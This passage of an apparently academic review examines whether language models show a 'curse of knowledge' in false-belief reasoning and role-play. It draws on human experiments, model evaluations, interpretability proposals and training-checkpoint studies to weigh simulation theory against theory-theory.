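Saxe accepts that simulation theory can easily explain the curse of knowledge. But someone using a theory of mind could be egocentric too, by following the rule of thumb that others know what we know. The bead error is therefore better evidence for theory-theory than the curse of knowledge is for simulation theory, though it doesn't rule out a hybrid account.

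### How strong is the curse of knowledge in people?

*The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) reports the best-known test with adults. A girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, one of four, and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four, so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated the chance that Vicki would look in each container first.

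Those who knew that the violin was in the red container gave red an average of 34%, compared with 23% among those who knew only that it had moved. They also gave blue, the correct answer, 59% instead of 71%. Knowing that the violin was in the purple container had no significant effect on a third group. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowing where the violin is distorts judgement when Vicki might plausibly look there anyway.

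Later estimates of the effect's size differ. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven versions of the experiment with 3,074 participants. They estimated the effect at 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the original 0.47. Detecting an effect that small would usually require almost 400 people per group, and Birch and Bloom had about 50. But Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, found the effect in all three experiments when the character resembled the participants. Across the experiments, the bias was about as large when the character was a dog. That is a little awkward for simulation theory, because people should be less inclined to use their own minds as a model of a dog's.

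*Rethinking Egocentric Bias* (O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs, 2023) used a more direct measure. Participants watched scenes about hidden keys and answered questions such as "where does she think the keys are?" by moving a computer mouse to one of two answers. If their own knowledge had interfered, the mouse should have drifted towards the keys' real location on its way to the right answer. No such drift appeared in any of the three experiments.

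They also explain why slower answers to false-belief questions are not enough to show a bias. People are often slower to report even the keys' real location after a false-belief story, perhaps because they have two conflicting places in mind. A bias should show up as an additional cost for questions about the false belief. The same comparison works for language models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. If e is the probability a model gives to the wrong place, then

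bias = [e(belief, away) − e(belief, watched)] − [e(reality, away) − e(reality, watched)],

where "away" and "watched" refer to whether Anna missed the move. The second bracket removes the general difficulty of a story with two conflicting places.

Adults probably have a small curse of knowledge on some tasks, but it does not show up reliably in human mindreading, so a model without one may still be like people.

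### GPT-5 shows no curse of knowledge

Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, gave the violin task to GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In all three conditions, GPT-5 estimated an almost 100% chance that the character would look in the blue container first. Its estimate didn't depend on whether it had information about the object's real location or on how much reasoning it was allowed.

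The older models made different mistakes from people. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container a probability of only 12% to 35% and spread the rest over the other containers, as if asked where the object could be. GPT-4o did better when it was told the object's location, giving blue about 77% instead of 43%, which is the opposite of a curse of knowledge. When it still made a mistake with this information, it usually chose the container now in the blue one's old position. When the violin is in the red container, this error looks exactly like a severe curse of knowledge. Only the purple condition shows that GPT-4o was choosing by position rather than by the violin's location.

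GPT-5's result does not refute simulation theory, because a simulator with perfect quarantine would also give blue 100%, as would a theory-user or a registration tracker. It does count against the more specific idea that GPT-5 simulates people with a quarantine as leaky as the one Birch and Bloom attributed to adults. Even this is uncertain, since the model's activations could contain a weaker pull towards the real location that doesn't show in the percentages it writes down.

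GPT-5 may also have recognised the task. When Yongsatianchot asked it to predict how people would respond, it mentioned research findings in its reasoning in 46% to 62% of cases. It predicted that people would give blue 80% to 85%, but they actually gave it 59% to 71%.

Sharing a bias with people would not show that a model shares their way of mindreading either. Trott, Taylor and Jones (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models. Both people and models were more inclined to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the", and the effect was about as large in people as in a typical model. Learning which words go together could therefore be enough to produce this bias, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues also suspected. But it could not explain how people respond to what John knows, because they were more sensitive to this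 than the models were.

### Characters who know too much

Models leak far more knowledge when they speak as a character than GPT-5's result suggests. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two mechanics mention in Spanish that someone has hidden a mirror in the warehouse. A character who knows no Spanish overhears them. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the model playing the character answers that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

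Zhang wrote 480 scenes like this. Each has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact, such as a glove in the church instead of a broom in the stairwell. This makes it possible to subtract lucky guesses:

net use = share of replies that use the scene's own fact − share that use its twin's fact.

A model that ignores the hidden fact should score about 0 percentage points, and one that always reveals it should score 100. In the first study, 11 open-weight models averaged 67 points when the character could not understand the speech and 72 when the character could not hear it.

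When asked in a separate prompt whether the character understood the speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where models answered correctly, net use was still 68 points. In one reply, the character denied understanding the speech and then reported some of its content: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

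The leak also affected the models' predictions of what characters would do. Four of the models had to choose which of two places a character would search. Changing the hidden fact so that it pointed to a particular place raised the share of choices for that place by 49 to 63 percentage points.

Most proprietary models did much better when Zhang gave them the main conditions of the first study. The table shows each model's highest net use in any of four conditions.

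| Model | Highest net use, in points |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.8 |

These models used the same kind of information in about 99% of replies when the character could perceive it, so they weren't just refusing to answer.

However, good behaviour could depend on trivial details of the prompt. Changing only how the prompt laid out the scene's state raised Gemma-4-31B's net use of unheard speech from 0 to 62 points. Describing the character differently raised Qwen3.8-27B's from 9 to 68. When Zhang combined four such changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1.

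### Is the leak a failed simulation?

These results look like what simulation theory predicts when quarantine fails, but several simpler processes could also produce them.

Copying nearby text can explain only part of the leak. Zhang left out foreign words that resembled their English equivalents, so a model had to translate Japanese speech to reveal what someone had said. But models leaked unheard English speech 27 points more than foreign speech when the prompts described the two limits in the same way, and copying may account for some of that difference.

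A model may also represent the character's ignorance correctly but fail to use it when it writes dialogue. This would be another example of the gap Saxena and colleagues found between recognising a mental state and applying it. This explanation fits the models' accurate answers about what characters could perceive, as well as the effect of layout, which should not change what a character knows. Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what someone had said, but 50 when the companion asked what to do next, so some of the leak may come from a tendency to answer questions helpfully. Weak control over dialogue can't be the whole explanation, though, because hidden facts also affected where characters searched.

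A third possibility is that the model writes as an all-knowing author. Zhang tested this by asking models to write the character's line as the author of the scene instead of speaking as the character. Net use was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, only about 6 points below the role-play figures. So most of the leak doesn't depend on the model taking on the character's identity. Zhang suggests that models have learned from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for readers and reports things that characters don't notice.

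This counts against explaining the leak as the assistant's failed attempt to put itself in the character's place. It doesn't rule out simulation by a subsystem, because an author also has to work out what a character would say. A theory-user could fail in the same way, by correctly working out what the character knows and then ignoring it. Unlike in false-belief tasks, the characters in Zhang's scenes are ignorant rather than mistaken. A model can fail these scenes without attributing a belief to anyone.

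### When the mistaken person is the user

Another kind of reality bias appears when people tell a model what they believe. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and truth. On questions about a belief the speaker had just stated in the first person, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

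The newer models in the study averaged 95% on false beliefs held by a third person, but only 62.6% on those held by the user. If the models' own knowledge affected how they simulated the believer, it should have affected both scores, since the models knew the facts equally well in each case. The difference more likely arises because developers train chat models to correct users' false claims, and a model may do this even when the user asks only what the user believes. Such correction is a reality bias, but it may have little to do with how models work out beliefs.

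### Tracing a mistake to its source

A better test would use a story in which different kinds of leak lead to different wrong answers. Suppose Anna leaves her keys in the drawer, and Ben moves them to the car while she is out. The car is parked on the street, but Anna thinks it is in the garage. Researchers would then ask whether Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer, on the street or in the garage.

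| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| drawer | nothing leaked |
| street | the model gave its own answer instead of Anna's |
| garage | the model's knowledge that the keys are in the car entered its reasoning about Anna |

Nobody in the story has reason to think the keys are in the garage. A model would reach the answer "garage" by combining something only it and Ben know with something only Anna believes. A simulation with faulty quarantine should make this mistake, because it would run on a mixture of real and pretend inputs. But a theory-user who assumed that Anna knew about the move would also answer "garage", so researchers would have to look inside the model to distinguish the two.

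Researchers could start with stories in which the model makes this mistake on its own. If they replaced "car" with "shed" in the model's record of where the keys are, its answer about Anna should change to "shed". In stories the model gets right, the same replacement should leave the answer at "drawer". Together, these results would show that the mistake comes from the record the model uses for its own answers about the keys.

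The next step would be to alter the model's inference that things are wherever their container is. As in the blue-bag test, this should change both the model's own answers about the keys and its mistaken answers about Anna, whether the model is a simulator or a theory-user that relies on its general reasoning.

Where the leak occurs also matters. If replacing the record changed the answer about Anna only through the final position in late layers, where Prakash and colleagues found the answer word, the mistake would look more like competition between two finished answers. Steele and colleagues found that removing the belief router was enough to make models report the true colour, which shows that reality bias can arise without a faulty simulation.

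Gemma-4-31B would be a good model to study because the prompt's layout can determine whether it leaks a fact or keeps it hidden. Researchers could copy activations from a layout where the model keeps the fact hidden into one where it leaks the fact, and look for the smallest part of the model whose copied activations stop the leak. They could then disable that part while the model answers ordinary false-belief questions. If the model began to say that Anna thinks the keys are in the bag, where they really are, but could still report what she had seen, the same mechanism would be keeping the model's own knowledge out of its answers in both tasks.

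## When belief tracking appears during training and with scale

Most research on belief tracking uses finished models, but a few developers release checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use these to study the order in which abilities appear, much as psychologists do with children. The three theories of mindreading imply different orders.

### The order each theory predicts

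If training gives a model an abstract concept of belief, as theory-theory expects, many abilities should improve at about the same time. The model can use the same belief variable to answer questions about what Anna thinks, where she will look and whether the bag will surprise her. Desire tracking may appear earlier, as it does in children. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) presents this order as a puzzle, because people can want things that aren't so just as they can believe them. Foster and Westra explain the order by arguing that only belief requires meta-representation.

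Simulation theory implies that a model can't attribute to others conclusions it can't yet reach itself. It has to learn to track the keys before it can work out where Anna thinks they are. It may then show reality bias until it learns to keep Ben's move out of the simulation. After that, its answers about Anna should improve whenever its own tracking does.

Minimal accounts predict that limited tracking will appear first. A model that stores registrations should pass ordinary stories about moved objects while it still fails the gift story. It should learn to handle beliefs about identity, and unfamiliar combinations of beliefs, much later or not at all.

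### Large models need a lot of text

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, measured false-belief performance at different points in the training of two model families. They tested OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion. They used the same 192 passages as Kouwenhoven and colleagues, which came from 12 templates. The OLMo 2 models were trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the Pythia models on about 300 billion.

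The Pythia models stayed at chance whatever their size, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved, late in the main training phase. The two families differed in the kind of text they learned from as well as the amount, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a model needs both enough parameters and enough text. Consistent with this, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored above 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to settle above chance on false-belief passages. Pythia's training stopped at about that point.

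Even the successful models' accuracy depended on the wording. Averaged over its checkpoints, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 67.5% of false-belief passages correctly when the last sentence contained "thinks", and 29.5% when it described an action instead. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter model were 61.8% and 28.4%. By the end of the main training phase, the larger model scored slightly above chance on the passages without "thinks". Its biggest later gains on these passages came from post-training, in which developers train a model on example answers and on preferences between answers.

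### Tracking facts comes earlier

Rivière and colleagues also asked where the object was at the start and end of each story, and who had put it in each place. The 13-billion-parameter model generally improved on these factual questions before the false-belief questions, and it ended up better at the factual ones.

Results from fully trained models suggest the same order. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested how well people and models follow objects through short stories. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters already did about as well as people. The 12-billion-parameter version chose the right location 89.6% of the time, but performed at chance on false beliefs in the other study.

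Simulation theory predicts this order, but a model that used a theory or stored registrations would also have to track the keys before it could work out where Anna thinks they are. The Pythia results show that tracking objects isn't enough for this. Those models may have failed to connect what Anna saw with what she thinks, or failed to keep the real location out of the answer.

### Why true-belief accuracy falls

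As OLMo 2 models get larger, they do better on false-belief passages and often worse on true-belief ones. It would be odd if learning about beliefs made a model worse at the easier case, but accuracy reflects both how much the model favours the old location in general and how much its answer depends on what the character saw.

The table separates them, using the accuracies that Kouwenhoven and colleagues report for the end of the main training phase. It shows how often each model names the old location. A perfect model would name it in 100% of stories where the character missed the move and 0% of stories where the character watched it, a difference of 100 points. Each percentage comes from 48 passages.

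| Parameters and wording | Missed the move | Watched the move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, "thinks" | 29% | 25% | 4 |
| 1 billion, "goes to get" | 25% | 23% | 2 |
| 7 billion, "thinks" | 56% | 31% | 25 |
| 7 billion, "goes to get" | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| 13 billion, "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| 13 billion, "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 |
| 32 billion, "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 |
| 32 billion, "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 58 |

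The larger models name the old location more often even when the character watched the move, especially after "thinks", so their true-belief accuracy is lower. But their answers also depend more on what the character saw. This effect is largest in the 32-billion-parameter model with both wordings, although that model gets only 35% of true-belief passages right after "thinks".

The same shift seems to happen within a single training run. Late in the main phase, the 13-billion-parameter model suddenly got worse at true-belief passages with "thinks" and, at the same time, better at false-belief passages without it. Rivière and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the model relies too much on surface features such as the verb. A stronger tendency to name the old location would produce both changes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because without "thinks" the model still named the new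 location in 90% of the stories where the character had watched.

### One character's ignorance affects answers about another

In another test, Rivière and colleagues changed only the name in the last sentence, so that it was about the character who had moved the object. The keys story would then end with "Ben thinks the keys are in the". Ben put them in the bag himself, so the answer is always "bag".

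With "thinks", the finished 13-billion-parameter model favoured the old location even for this character. Of the other models, only the 14-million-parameter Pythia made the same mistake. The researchers estimated that "thinks" made the larger model's odds of favouring the old location about nine times higher, and that these odds were about two and a half times higher when the other character had missed the move.

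None of the three theories predicts this mistake. A belief variable and a registration each belong to a particular person, so Anna's should not affect an answer about Ben. If a simulation of Ben included the model's own knowledge, that would favor the correct answer, because Ben knows where the keys are. The mistake looks more like the effect of a general signal that someone in the story has missed something. Some belief probes and steering vectors may also detect this signal.

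Throughout training, when asked who first put the object in its original place, the model also tended to name the character who later moved it. Rewording the questions so that they differed only in the location did not change this in the finished model. A model with a reliable record linking Anna, the keys and the drawer should answer this question easily, unless it can't use that record to answer questions about who did what.

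### How much word statistics explain

Trott and colleagues used the same passages to compare 41 finished models with 613 people. People answered 82.7% correctly, the best models 74.5% and the average model 56.4%. Only 14 of the models were reliably sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher on average. The amount of training text had no clear independent effect. This is compatible with Rivière and colleagues' finding that the amount matters mainly in larger models.

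They also tested whether patterns in language could account for the human answers. For each model, they tried to predict people's choices from the probabilities it gave to the two locations. Adding whether the character had seen the move always improved the prediction, so none of the models fully accounted for people's sensitivity to what the character had seen. The model that matched people best accounted for only 26% of the variation in their answers between passages.

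People's use of what a character saw therefore goes beyond the word statistics that these models have learned, whereas the effect of "thinks" does not. This may be a limit of the models rather than of learning from text, since the largest had about 32 billion parameters and newer ones such as GPT-5 are almost perfect on simple false-belief tasks. The agreement between the three studies is also weaker evidence than it might be, because they share the same 12 templates and all rely partly on OLMo 2.

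### Following belief mechanisms through training

These results are about behaviour, and two models can gain the same ability at the same time through different mechanisms. Some internal evidence shows an effect of scale. Probes read a character's beliefs more accurately in larger models, and Steele and colleagues could study how models separate belief from reality only in those larger than about 3 billion parameters, because smaller ones confused the two. But no published study appears to have followed the probes, lookbacks, value slots or routers for *inferred* beliefs across training checkpoints. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' steering vector for "thinks" also came from a finished model.

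The closest work is on beliefs stated outright in the text. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a team of AI agents to design and run experiments on Pythia-1B. A typical prompt contained the statement that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, followed by a question about either where James thinks it is or where it really is (New Jersey).

One attention head mattered most for reporting what James thinks. Disabling it lowered accuracy on questions about his belief from 86% to 34% and had much less effect on questions about the facts. Disabling three other heads lowered accuracy on the fact questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 100%. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model could already report the belief well. It learned to give the fact despite the stated belief later and more gradually.

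Here correct answers about belief seem to appear before correct answers about reality, the reverse of what Rivière and colleagues found. This is probably because a model can answer about James's belief by copying "Los Angeles" from the previous sentence, but to answer about reality it has to recall a fact and avoid copying. Pythia-1B was at chance when it had to infer beliefs, so the head that outputs James's belief is not evidence of mindreading on any of the three theories.

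Wang and colleagues also found that disabling this head hurt performance more and more as training went on, although the model could already do the task early. Other heads may have performed the task at first. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that only about a third of the heads that performed induction, the copying described earlier, either early in training or at the end did so at both points. Researchers should therefore search for the mechanism again at every checkpoint rather than only follow the heads they found in the finished model.

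### What a checkpoint study would measure

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) shows what such a study could look like. It uses unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Early in training, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters favored the repeated name, "John", and its accuracy fell to 32% before rising almost to 100%. At the low point, attention heads that copy the repeated name were already active, but the head that later suppresses it had barely developed. Disrupting the activations at the second "John" improved the model's performance at the low point and made it much worse at the end of training.

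The same information thus went from harmful to helpful. Information about Ben's move could change roles in a similar way. An immature model might use it only to answer "bag", whereas a mature one might also use it to work out what Anna has missed. To detect this change, researchers would have to repeat their interventions at each checkpoint, measuring how well the model answers, which activations control its answers, and whether those activations also control its answers to other questions.

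| Result across checkpoints | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The same directions begin to control answers about location, identity and action at about the same time | theory-theory |
| Whenever the model's own object tracking changes, the beliefs it attributes change at the same checkpoint | simulation, or a theory that relies on the model's general reasoning |
| One record controls beliefs about location long before the model can pass the gift story, and until then it treats the gift and the parcel as one object | a minimal account |
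| Different directions come to control each type of question at different times | separate rules for each type of question |

The second row is a natural version of the blue-bag test. Until a model learns that things move with their containers, it should make mistakes about where the keys are. If it works out Anna's beliefs by simulation, it should stop making mistakes about the keys and about her beliefs at the same checkpoint. If it uses separate principles about other people, its answers about her could change earlier or later.

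Researchers could also look for a shared cause by moving part of a later checkpoint into an earlier one. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an earlier checkpoint the attention patterns of a later one, and it gained most of an ability it had not yet learned. If one such transplant improved answers about thoughts, actions and surprise together, that would be better evidence for a common mechanism than their improving at the same time during training.

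### Why the order is weak evidence

Models tend to learn harder tasks later, whatever the mechanism. Answering a false-belief question takes everything needed to answer a question about the keys' location, plus an account of what Anna saw. Researchers could control for some of this added difficulty by including questions about outdated photographs, which create a similar conflict between past and present. If a model mastered both kinds of question at the same checkpoint, that conflict would probably explain more of the delay than belief would.

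Timing also varies by chance. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten training runs for each of several sizes of Pythia model, with different random starting weights. The same ability appeared at different times in different runs, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. A single run is therefore weak evidence that one ability normally precedes another. However, the models in that study had at most 410 million parameters, making them much smaller than the models that have learned to pass false-belief tasks.

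A model's size can greatly change when it learns abilities without changing their order. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), OLMo 2 models learned to copy a repeated label before they learned to hold back when no label fitted. The 1-billion-parameter model learned to hold back between 315 and 839 billion tokens, while the 7-billion-parameter model could mostly do so by 42 billion. If checkpoints are far apart, two abilities that a large model learns one after the other may seem to appear together, which could be mistaken for the general change that theory-theory predicts.

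Training text is also very different from a child's experience. Children watch people look for things long before they can read about it, while a language model learns from far more words than anyone encounters in a lifetime. The statistics of those words can affect what it learns first. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes a phase in which models compare things such as countries by how common they are, and traces it to the uneven frequency of names in text. The frequency of stories in which someone misses a change, and of sentences in which "thinks" introduces a mistake, could similarly influence belief tracking. Young children find false beliefs harder than true ones, but the larger OLMo 2 models do worse on true beliefs than false ones after the word "thinks".

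Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked that their exact passages were not in OLMo 2's training data, but the model may still have learned from other stories with the same plot. They suggest training models on text without the standard false-belief stories. If such a model learned to track beliefs just as early and did equally well on new kinds of story, familiarity with the plot would be much less likely to explain its performance.
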